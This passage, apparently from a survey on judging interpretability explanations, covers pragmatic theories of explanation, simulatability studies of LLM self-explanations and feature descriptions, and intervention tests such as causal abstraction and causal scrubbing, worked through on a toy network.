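Requiring an explanation to cite new facts can rule out informative explanations. Suppose a house burns down, and Bob already knows that it had a thatched roof and that there was a drought, but not which of them mattered. "Because the roof was thatched" cites a fact he already knows, but it tells him that the thatch contributed to the fire. We could instead require only that Bob doesn't already know that the cited fact was a cause.

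Harding and colleagues also give a counterexample to that. Bob was late to meet Charlie, and had forgotten Charlie's birthday the week before. He knows Charlie is cross partly because he was late, but wonders whether the birthday is another reason. If Bob takes Alice's explanation, "because you were late", literally, he learns nothing new. But he can reason that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he needn't apologise for it.

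Requiring novelty would be especially awkward in interpretability, because a researcher can read every activation before hearing an explanation. A useful explanation identifies which of those values made a difference. The birthday example also suggests that readers may wrongly infer that anything an explanation leaves out didn't matter. That inference is reasonable only if whoever produced the explanation would have included anything that did matter. An automatic method may leave out a component because its score fell below a cutoff, or because the method never examined it.

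### How the virtues follow from usefulness

Harding and colleagues try to derive familiar virtues of explanation from the speaker's helpfulness instead of building them into the definition. For cases where the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, Harding and colleagues suggest imagining a game in which the listener picks one variable to change. The score is the probability, across different background conditions, that changing this variable would change the outcome.

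Suppose that 10 percent of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 60 percent of the time, independently. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters only during a drought, so it scores 0.6, while changing the drought scores 0.1, and the speaker should mention the roof. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought, so it scores 0.4, while changing the drought scores 0.9, and the speaker should mention the drought. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose causes in this way, preferring the unusual one when both were necessary and the usual one when either was enough. The game also favours non-sensitive relationships, since a variable scores well if it makes a difference under many background conditions.

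Their pigeon example shows that the right level of detail depends partly on the available words. Suppose Bob wants to buy more cards for the pigeon and knows only that it pecks at scarlet. If Alice says "because it's red", he can infer that blue cards won't work, since otherwise she would have said "because it's coloured". If she says "because it's scarlet", he will probably infer that only scarlet works. But no single word means "scarlet or blue". If that phrase is too much trouble to say, Alice might say "scarlet" even when the pigeon also pecks at blue, so Bob can't rule out blue cards.

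The features of a network often lack convenient names, so a researcher may label one with the nearest short description. A reader who sees only the label "Texas" can't tell whether the feature responds exactly to Texas or to something more complicated.

Wording can also matter when two descriptions refer to the same thing. "The short circuit caused the fire" is usually a better explanation than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire", even if the short circuit was that event. Harding and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of working out what the second phrase refers to. For the same reason, "the Texas feature was active" may be a better explanation than "feature 48,112 was active", even if both refer to the same feature.

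Harding and colleagues' theory has two limits that matter for networks. It assumes that listeners understand every message correctly, however complicated, and it penalizes complexity in the speaker's reward but not in the goodness of the explanation. A million-row table would therefore count as just as good as the short rule, although a speaker would avoid it. Harding and colleagues mention an alternative in which listeners can misunderstand complicated messages, which would fit the table better. The theory also assumes that the listener already knows which variables exist, but explanations of networks often introduce features the reader has never heard of. Harding and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

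### Feeling that one understands

Readers are poor judges of how much they can do with an explanation. Ylikoski describes experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, published in 2002, on what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale for rating their knowledge and then rated how well they understood many devices and systems. They next did the following, rating their initial understanding again after each step:

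1. They explained in detail how some of the devices worked.
2. They answered questions that experts considered central to understanding each device.
3. They read a short but thorough explanation by an expert.

Across several studies, the ratings dropped sharply as participants went through these steps, and many were shocked by how little they knew. People were fairly accurate about how well they knew facts, procedures and stories, so general overconfidence alone doesn't explain the drop.

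Keil suggested several causes. People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. They may also know what a part does and assume they know how it works. They can't easily test themselves because it is often unclear what a complete explanation would look like. They also rarely have to explain things.

All of these could affect someone reading an explanation of a network. An attribution graph shows the connections, so the reader may not notice how few of them they could reproduce or use. A label such as "say a capital" describes what a group of features does, but not how the network computes it. Ylikoski argues that scientists are probably prone to the illusion too, because they use the same mental abilities as everyone else and usually have no expert answer to compare with their own.

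Interpretability researchers have the advantage that they can check many of their predictions by running the network, but they have to make the predictions first. Someone who reads an explanation only after seeing the output may feel that it made the output obvious. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a weak test, and it is better to have them predict what the network will do next.

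### Is the standard subjective?

If the quality of an explanation depends on the reader, it may seem to be a matter of opinion. Harding and colleagues quote a version of this worry from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who compares the conventions of scientific communication to the atmosphere that distorts an astronomer's view of the stars. On this view, a philosopher should study those conventions only to see past them to the explanatory facts.

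Saatsi's account of explanatory power answers part of the objection. He distinguishes a factive dimension, the true information an explanation contains, from a pragmatic dimension, people's ability to use that information. The factive dimension doesn't depend on the reader, and it sets an upper limit on the pragmatic one because nobody can get more true information out of an explanation than it contains. Pleasing readers doesn't by itself improve an explanation on either dimension.

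The pragmatic dimension depends on readers but not on their opinions. Whether a ladder is long enough depends on the height of the wall, but anyone can measure both. Similarly, once we specify the reader, the tools they may use and the questions they have to answer, their answers are objectively correct or incorrect. We can check answers about a network's output by running the network.

Disagreements between readers can also be less serious than they look. In an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician attributes a death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a city planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Bas van Fraassen took this to show that explanations have no single relation in common. Harding and colleagues reply that all four cite parts of the same network of causes, each choosing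 the part their audience can use.

Someone still has to decide which readers and questions matter, because facts about the network don't determine that. An explanation in logical notation may be excellent for a programmer and useless to a hospital administrator, so researchers who report a ranking of explanations should say which readers it is for.

### Readers with computers

A computer makes the million-row table much more useful. It can quickly compare all 524,288 pairs of rows that differ only in the seventh input and show that this input never matters. The rule loses most of its advantage over the table on any question the reader can use the computer to answer.

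The table can even be easier to use than a short rule. Suppose the 20 inputs are the digits of a binary number, and the output is on when that number is prime. The rule is easy to state, but someone with a pencil would have to try dividing 1,000,003 by 168 primes before concluding that the output is on. They could instead look up the answer in a table sorted by number. Someone with a computer could easily use either. Cognitive salience is therefore not the same as brevity, and measuring it requires specifying the reader's tools.

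Anyone with a copy of a network and a computer can find out what the network would do on any input by running it. If an explanation is judged only by how well it lets someone answer counterfactual questions, the weights might then count as a perfect explanation, which seems to threaten the whole standard. Saatsi quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner as saying he was glad that the computer understood a certain problem, "but I would like to understand it too."

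Excluding tools altogether would be too strict because, as Ylikoski points out, scientists ordinarily think with diagrams, notation and instruments. It is better to compare readers with and without the explanation, as Barez and colleagues suggest, and to allow the same tools in both cases. Harding and colleagues' measure of goodness also has this form.

Someone who can run the network doesn't need an explanation to answer questions about a single input, though an explanation may be faster. But nobody can run it on every possible prompt to find out whether any would lead to a dangerous output, or what kind of change to a prompt would prevent one. An explanation still deserves credit if it helps the reader answer such questions or choose which prompts to try.

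An AI assistant complicates the comparison because it can reason for the reader. If it reads a long technical explanation and correctly answers the reader's questions about it, the two can do more together, but the reader alone may have learned very little. Ylikoski describes a similar problem in science, where researchers depend on specialists whose work they aren't competent to judge. They can't use their own sense of understanding to judge what those specialists understand, so they rely on signs such as reputation.

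Which ability to test depends on how people will use the explanation. If an engineer will always have the assistant, it makes sense to test the two together. If the engineer is supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes, the engineer must be able to answer at least some of the questions alone.

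## Testing explanations by what people and models can predict from them

The direct way to test how much readers can infer from an explanation of a model is to have them predict what the model will do. Researchers call what this test measures simulatability, because readers use the explanation to simulate the model in their heads. The readers can be people or language models standing in for them.

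### Two rounds of prediction

A full test has five steps:

1. The researchers record the model's output on one input and obtain an explanation of it.
2. They choose new inputs and run the model on them, but keep the outputs hidden.
3. Readers see the original input and output, without the explanation, and predict the output on each new input.
4. Readers see the explanation and predict again.
5. The explanation's score is the readers' accuracy in the second round minus their accuracy in the first.

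Some researchers put the same readers through both rounds. Others compare two groups, as Barez and colleagues suggest.

The first round is necessary because people can often predict a model's answers without an explanation. In an experiment from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, human participants knew a language model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. When the follow-up only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", they were right 82 percent of the time without an explanation and 84 percent with one. The 84 percent alone would make the explanations look excellent, but many participants expected the same answer whenever the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question.

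An explanation can also reveal the answer. In older tests, readers predicted the model's output on the same input the explanation was about. An explanation ending "so the answer is yes" makes this easy, but it may teach readers nothing about how the model behaves on other inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore tested readers only on inputs other than the one explained.

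An explanation can leak answers even when readers are tested on new inputs. Suppose a model answers questions about a document that the reader can't see. An explanation that quotes the document may improve the reader's predictions by revealing the answers to other questions, even if the quoted sentence had no influence on the model. Researchers can prevent this by showing readers, in both rounds, everything the model saw.

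### Simulation precision and simulation generality

Chen and colleagues allow a reader to say that an explanation doesn't settle what the model would do. They call an input simulatable if the reader can make a prediction about it, and they score each explanation in two ways:

- Simulation precision is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of simulatable inputs.
- Simulation generality is 1 minus the average similarity between two simulatable inputs.

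In the toy network, for example, the actual run is a=1, b=1, c=0, which leaves seven other inputs to test. We can measure the similarity of two inputs by the share of the three switches on which they agree, so 0,0,0 and 0,1,0 have a similarity of 2/3.

| Explanation | Simulatable inputs | Correct predictions | Simulation precision | Simulation generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On when a and b are on, and off otherwise | 7 | 4 | 57% | 0.57 |
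| When c is off, on when a and b are on, and off otherwise | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.44 |
| On when "(a and b) or c" is true, and off otherwise | 7 | 7 | 100% | 0.57 |

The second explanation's simulatable inputs are 0,0,0; 0,1,0; and 1,0,0. Their three pairs have similarities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which average 5/9, so the generality is 4/9. This explanation is more precise than the first because it states when it applies, a merit that Blanchard and colleagues call guidance. It is somewhat less general because all its inputs have c off.

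Generality measures the variety of the inputs an explanation covers, not their number. An explanation that covered only the opposite inputs 0,0,0 and 1,1,1 would score 1, well above the full rule. When the inputs are questions in words, the score also depends on how similarity is defined. Chen and colleagues used two measures of shared wording and one that compares numerical representations of whole sentences. Under the first two, rewordings of the same question count as variety.

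### Convincing explanations and predictive ones

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old models, on two tasks. One was to answer yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the other was to choose the better of two replies to an online post. The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying them afterwards. Chen and colleagues also prompted language models to write new inputs for each explanation, ten for the first task and six for the second.

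For the yes/no questions, the readers were paid online workers who had passed a qualifying exam. They judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each new question. They could fill gaps with their own general knowledge but had to accept what the explanation said, however odd. For example, they should infer from "omnivores can use chopsticks" that the model would say pigs can use chopsticks. If the model didn't know that pigs are omnivores, it could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, and the prediction would still count as wrong.

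GPT-4's explanations had a simulation precision of 81 percent when it reasoned before answering and 84 percent when it justified its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5's explanations scored about 77 percent in both cases. In one failure, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, because most people in Morocco don't eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said no when asked.

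To check the method, Chen and colleagues had the model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the test can detect very bad explanations.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent it was. Across the four explanations of the same input, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Noise in the plausibility ratings can't fully account for this, since different people's ratings correlated at 0.39. They concluded that training models to give explanations people approve of might not make the models easier to predict. The result is also relevant to the illusion of explanatory depth, because readers who find an explanation convincing may assume they could use it to predict the model.

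This study had no first round, so its figures measure how often readers were right with an explanation, but not how much the explanation helped.

### Predicting longer answers

A reader can predict some of what a summary will contain, though not its exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, used this to extend the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. A language model split each explanation into separate points, such as "the summary should include the key event". For summaries, a new article counted as simulatable if it contained everything the explanation mentioned, and precision was the share of those points that appeared in the tested model's summary of that article. For medical suggestions, the researchers checked the explanation's patient details against the new question and its suggested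 actions against the new answer.

Students checked 15 explanations by GPT-4 Turbo for each task and style of explanation, with three new inputs for each:

| Task | Style of explanation | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Reasoning first | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summary | Justification afterwards | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestion | Reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestion | Justification afterwards | 0.59 | 0.26 |

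Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than answers that depend on knowledge. But the medical test itself worked less well than the summarising test. The language model split 96 percent of the summary explanations correctly but only 57 percent of the medical ones, and 52 of its 90 new medical questions were simulatable.

The high scores for summaries are also hard to interpret without a first round, because almost anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event even without reading an explanation.

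### People gained less than models did

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* included both rounds. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent with explanations. That is a difference of roughly 14 answers in 700 (about 100 questions of each of seven kinds), which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

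Judging by the volunteers' notes, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. Volunteers struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

Language models seemed to benefit far more as readers than people did. Averaged over three explained models and all question types, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 31 points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44 percent of the questions without an explanation and 77 percent with one. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81 to 85 percent, but its overall score rose from 36 to 66 percent. If it had guessed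 at random whenever it declined, the scores would have been about 64 and 77 percent, and the gain would have been 14 points instead of 30.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the readers were also language models. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model they were predicting. For the models whose explanations helped most, readers corrected roughly a third of their wrong predictions.

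### When an explanation supplies the facts

This kind of test can compare very different explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026), who also ran the study with the 28 volunteers, compared models' own explanations with attributions to parts of the input. They turned the attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation.

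Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. In each of 1,204 pairs, the new input was another question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted the model's answer to it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
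| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The model's justification afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that the unit of evidence matters and that fluency doesn't guarantee usefulness. For Llama 3, the most influential sentence in the passage added 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a sentence chosen at random.

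But these explanations may have leaked facts from the passage. Hong and Roth say the reader sees the passage in both rounds, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the questions, the model's first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. A reader without the passage would learn a lot from any explanation that quoted it. In one example, the reader had to predict an answer about when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890, an odd guess if it could read the passage, which was about an Office of Western Medicine founded in 1263.

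A leak would also help explain why fluent rewriting did so badly. In one case, the quoted sentence gave both the fact that answered the original question and the date of an earlier invention. The rewritten version dropped the date, which a reader might have needed for the next question.

To separate facts about the passage from facts about the model, Hong and Roth also gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's behavior. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. They attribute most of the benefit to information about the task and a smaller part to information specific to the model. This comparison would be a useful control in any test of explanations.

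All these studies tested explanations in words, most of which the models produced themselves, so their scores don't measure how useful a circuit diagram or a feature label would be. Someone testing an explanation of a network's internals also needs a first round, fresh inputs and a check for leaks. They can ask readers to predict, for example, an output, the activation of a unit, or the effect of changing the network by hand.

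### Predicting when a feature is active

Researchers have mostly tested explanations by using them to predict activations. Many of the features they study come from sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. These networks can produce far more features than anyone could inspect, so language models write and test the feature descriptions.

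Bills and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a version of it:

1. Measure the feature's activation on every token of 50,000 short pieces of text, and convert the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 pieces with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the activations marked, and ask what makes the feature active.
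3. Give the resulting description to another language model and have it predict the activation on each token of ten other pieces. Five of these activate the feature strongly, and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The last two steps are a simulatability test in which the reader predicts an activation instead of an output. But an explanation can score well and still contain serious errors. Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons were active on all the texts that fit their descriptions and on no others. They found high error rates even for the descriptions that had seemed most certain.

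A description of a feature can test well and still be incomplete if the feature's strongest activations aren't typical. Suppose a feature is very active on mentions of Texas and moderately active on recipes. The 20 pieces of text that activate it most might all mention Texas. A language model shown those 20 would describe it as a Texas feature, and the description would do well when tested on five more top pieces, even though it leaves out recipes.

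Later methods also test weaker activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tests each description on 50 texts that activate the feature, with activations ranging from weak to strong, and 50 that don't. In "detection", a language model reads the description and decides whether each text activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether highlighted words within the text activate the feature. Describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

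A widely used benchmark, SAEBench, also has a language model predict which texts activate a feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score as the share of these yes/no predictions that are correct. The score depends heavily on what fraction of the texts activate the feature. A model that always answers "no" scores 50 percent if half the texts activate it and 99 percent if one in a hundred does.

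A balanced mix can hide how often a description leads to false positives when a feature is rare. Suppose a reader using a description is right about 90 percent of the texts that activate a feature and 90 percent of those that don't, so the description scores 90 percent on a balanced test. If only 1 percent of ordinary texts activate the feature, then out of 10,000 texts the reader correctly picks out 90 and wrongly picks out 990. More than nine in ten of the texts the reader picks out do not activate the feature.

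Researchers can look for such errors by testing the description on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that some researchers generate inputs to test a hypothesis about what activates a component. For example, a model might write sentences about Texas, and the researchers would check whether the supposed Texas feature is active on them.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a similar check on image models. They matched features to concepts that people had already labelled in pictures, then tested the features on pairs of artificial images that differed in exactly one attribute. A feature that represents that attribute should respond to the change. They found that splitting activations into more features could worsen this match.

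Other scores don't test a description. In *intruder detection*, one of the methods in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the reader has to find the text that doesn't belong among others that activate the same feature. Success suggests that the feature has a recognisable theme, but doesn't show whether anyone has described it correctly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o describe a feature from its strongest examples and grade it against a set of written criteria. The grade involves no predictions, so it is closer to a plausibility rating, although people checked a sample of the grades.

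Tests of feature descriptions need a first round without the description, just as tests of output explanations need one without the explanation. The title of *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) refers to "structural shortcuts" in the data for these tests. If the texts that activate a feature differ from the others in an obvious way, such as length, a scorer could tell them apart without the description. Giving the scorer a blank description, or one that belongs to another feature, would show how much of the score comes from such clues.

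### People with mechanistic explanations

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people predict a language model's outputs better when given an explanation of its internal mechanism. This is a serious gap, because the case for judging such explanations by what people can infer from them rests on evidence about how people use other kinds of explanation.

Barez and colleagues recommend filling this gap, and propose three tasks besides prediction. People could look for the cause of a model's error, with and without an explanation, while researchers record their accuracy and speed. They could suggest a fix, which researchers would then test. Several people could also describe the same feature, to see whether their descriptions agree. Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and that results may depend on expertise, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability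 researcher may mean nothing to a doctor, or vice versa.

Finding the cause of an output and predicting an output can be quite different abilities. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment on insulin advice, rules helped people identify the factor behind the system's advice but didn't help them predict the advice, and examples helped with neither. Under a typical rule, the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. A reader can identify alcohol as the factor from this rule, but can't tell what the system would do for someone who had drunk nothing and was about to exercise.

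Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw explanations of several individual decisions tended to generalise from them, usually incorrectly. An attribution graph also covers a single prompt, so it might help people find what influenced one answer without helping them predict the next. Only an experiment could establish that.

### Who picks the inputs

The choice of new inputs can affect accuracy more than the explanation does. Without explanations, the 28 volunteers' accuracy ranged from 36 percent on one kind of follow-up question to 82 percent on another. When they saw explanations, their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 points. The hardest kind of question changed an assumption behind the original question to reverse its answer. For example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin became one about whether a president would do so if France had one instead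 of a king.

Some methods choose inputs that suit the explanation. Chen and colleagues had language models write questions that the explanation seemed likely to settle, so their scores measure how reliable an explanation is where it appears to apply, not how much of the model's behaviour it leaves out. Even among these questions, people found only 59 percent simulatable in the yes/no task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover every relevant case, and say users and developers should decide which inputs they care about.

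A sample of real inputs represents ordinary use fairly well, but it may contain none of the rare cases that matter for safety. A critic trying to make the explanation fail will find more of those cases, but the resulting score will be a poor measure of ordinary use. Researchers can report both scores, as long as they decide how to choose the inputs before seeing the readers' answers. The choice doesn't always change the conclusion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* varied how far a new question could differ from the original, and explanations still helped.

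### Language models as substitute readers

Language models can read many explanations at low cost, and there is some evidence that they can stand in for human readers. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes/no questions, the average kappa was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person. Limpijankit and colleagues also found substantial agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and people, but the task was only to check whether certain points appeared in a text.

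The later experiment is less encouraging, because a language model made the same yes/no prediction as the human readers only about 60 percent of the time, and random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The size of the gain from an explanation also depends on which model reads it. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek-R1, the benefit of seeing Llama 3's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, although step-by-step reasoning still helped most.

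A language model may contain information that a person lacks, and it can often predict another model's answer by answering the question itself, especially if the two were trained on similar texts. Subtracting first-round accuracy removes this advantage from the score, but a model that starts with higher accuracy has less room to improve. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 was right 63 percent of the time without explanations and GPT-3.5 Turbo 41 percent, and GPT-4.1 then gained much less from the explanations. The same explanation could therefore seem nearly useless when tested with one reader and very helpful when tested with another.

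The first round doesn't correct for a reader that can compute more than a person. If the reader were a program, the million-row table for the 20-input network would score as well as the short rule. Before using models in place of people, researchers should check that explanations that help one also help the other. Checking that they agree on individual answers isn't enough, because two readers can agree fairly often and still gain very different amounts from an explanation.

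### Right predictions from a false account

Some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this were true, an account that predicted every output would also describe the model's reasoning correctly. The account of the toy network as checking "a or c" and "b or c" is a counterexample, because it is false but would have a simulation precision of 100 percent.

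The experiment with Llama 3 shows that an explanation can, in practice, improve predictions about a model without describing what went on inside it. Llama 3's reasoning helped a reader predict both Mistral and Qwen 2.5, although it was not an account of either model's internal workings.

A reader can also make wrong predictions from an accurate explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. If a model says "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, a reader who has a perfect account of it and predicts "yes" will still be wrong about a single run 10 percent of the time. Asking for an explanation can also change how well the model performs. Researchers should therefore use the same instructions for the original and new questions, and run each question several times.

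A false explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may be good enough for someone who only wants those predictions, but a researcher who plans to alter the model needs to know what its parts do. One way to check explanations of the parts is to test them on networks whose workings are already known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 notes on what individual components do. They then had four language models form and test hypotheses about each component and write explanations. All four produced useful explanations, though none was best throughout.

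Ordinary networks come without such notes, so researchers can instead ask readers to predict what will happen when someone patches an activation. The reader with the false account of the toy network would get some predictions of this kind wrong.

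## Testing explanations by changing the network's internals

Researchers can test an explanation without a reader if it is precise enough to run as a program. They can change something in the explanation, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. These tests can catch an explanation that predicts all of the unmodified network's outputs but is wrong about how the network produces them.

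### Matching changes

Causal abstraction, the main theory behind these tests, treats an explanation as a small causal model with variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. The researcher maps each variable to a part of the network. A causal model of the toy network might have a variable V1 that is on when a and b are both on, a variable V2 that copies c, and an output that is on when V1 or V2 is on. The natural mapping assigns V1 to h1 and V2 to h2.

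Testing the mapping takes two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the base but patches h1 with its value from the source run. They then work out what the causal model's output would be for the base if V1 had its value from the source. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory at length, calls such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output:

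IIA = swaps with matching outputs ÷ swaps tested

Suppose someone claims that h1 carries only a. Their causal model reads b and c directly from the input, and its output is on when "(V1 and b) or c" is true. The model gives the right output for all eight inputs, so only an intervention can show that the claim is wrong. The base in this table is the run a=1, b=1, c=0.

| Source run | h1 in the source | Network after the patch | Prediction if h1 carries "a and b" | Prediction if h1 carries a |
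|---|---|---|---|---|
| a=0, b=1, c=0 | 0 | off | off | off |
| a=1, b=0, c=0 | 0 | off | off | on (wrong) |

Patching h1 from the run where b is off distinguishes the two claims, but patching from the run where a is off doesn't. When only b is off, a is still on, so the patch would change nothing if h1 carried only a.

Eight possible bases and eight possible sources give 64 swaps of h1. The next table counts the correct predictions for each claim, including the added claim that h1 does nothing.

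| Claim about h1 | All 64 swaps | The 32 swaps with c off in the base | The 12 swaps that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries "a and b" | 64 | 32 | 12 |
| It carries a | 56 | 24 | 6 |
| It does nothing | 52 | 20 | 0 |

The claim that h1 carries a has an IIA of 87.5 percent over all 64 swaps, but the claim that h1 does nothing is right about 52 of them, or 81 percent. When c is on in the base, the output stays on whatever happens to h1, so almost any claim about h1 passes on those swaps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions researchers should evaluate. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the swaps and the score of a trivial claim for comparison.

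The false account of the toy network, in which h1 checks "a or c" and h2 checks "b or c", also predicts every ordinary output. But it correctly predicts the results of only 44 of the 64 swaps for each unit, or 69 percent. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) has a similar example, a small network that gives the right output for all four of its inputs. The causal model has two variables, with 16 swaps for each, and the network's output differs from the model's on six of the 32 swaps.

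### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different test called causal scrubbing. An explanation has to state which facts about the input each part of the network depends on. The researchers then replace each part's activation with one from a run on another input, chosen at random from the inputs that share those facts. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant can receive activations from any run. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

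Interchange interventions include changes that should alter the network's output, and the causal model has to predict the new output correctly. Causal scrubbing uses only changes that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, usually making them throughout the network at once, and tests whether the network still performs as well.

In the toy run a=1, b=1, c=0, if the claim is that h1 depends on "a and b", scrubbing can replace h1 only with its value from runs where both are on. In all of these runs h1 is 1, so the output stays on. If the claim is that h1 depends only on a, scrubbing can also use runs where a is on and b is off. In half of the runs it can now use, h1 is 0, so scrubbing turns the output off half the time, which shows that this claim is wrong.

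However, scrubbing can pass explanations that include too much. Suppose someone claims that h1 depends on a, b and c. The only run that agrees with the base on all three is the base itself, so scrubbing changes nothing and the claim passes. An interchange intervention can catch this mistake if the explanation also specifies what h1 does with c. For instance, if h1 carried all three inputs and alone determined the output, patching it from a run where only c is on would leave the output on. In the actual network, that patch turns the output off.

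Passing a scrubbing test is evidence that an explanation leaves out nothing important, but the explanation may still include details that don't matter. The test also usually averages performance over many inputs, so improvements on some can hide failures on others.

### Causes that single changes miss

When all three inputs of the toy network are on, h1 and h2 are both 1, and either is enough to turn the output on. Ablating either one alone leaves the output on, but ablating both turns it off. A researcher who tested one unit at a time might conclude that neither matters.

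Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that methods based on counterfactual changes systematically miss redundant causes. Philosophers call this redundancy overdetermination. For example, if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle at the same moment and it shatters, it would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown.

Each of those answers is correct, as is the answer that the toy network's output would have stayed on without h1. The mistake is to infer that removing both causes would also change nothing. An explanation can avoid this mistake by answering what-if questions about combinations of components, but a hundred components form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets.

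How often researchers miss such causes depends partly on what they measure. In the toy run, ablating h1 lowers the sum h1 + h2 from 2 to 1, so recording the sum reveals both causes. They would be much harder to find if a later step levelled off, so that a sum of 2 had almost the same effect as a sum of 1. Mueller grants that causes with the same effect generally add up in a network, which leaves each one detectable. At the time he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

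Earlier work had found a related pattern in the GPT-2 circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. Some attention heads in this circuit copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the team that first described the circuit in 2022 ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. The team called them backup heads. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts and keeps another from making a difference. Ablation reveals the main heads immediately, but the backups only after the main heads are removed.

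Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components and also making the opposite change, activating inactive components. With all three toy inputs off, setting either h1 or h2 to 1 turns the output on, so activation finds both. But activating components one at a time fails when a unit needs several inputs at once. The unit h1 needs both a and b, so when both are off, turning on only one leaves h1 off. Starting with both on avoids this problem, because turning off either one then turns h1 off.

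Chains of causes present a further problem, because dependence isn't always transitive. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would have survived without the boulder anyway. The same can happen in a network. Suppose that unit B copies unit A and the output is on when B − A is at least 0. With A on, ablating B turns the output off. Ablating A turns B off but leaves the output on.

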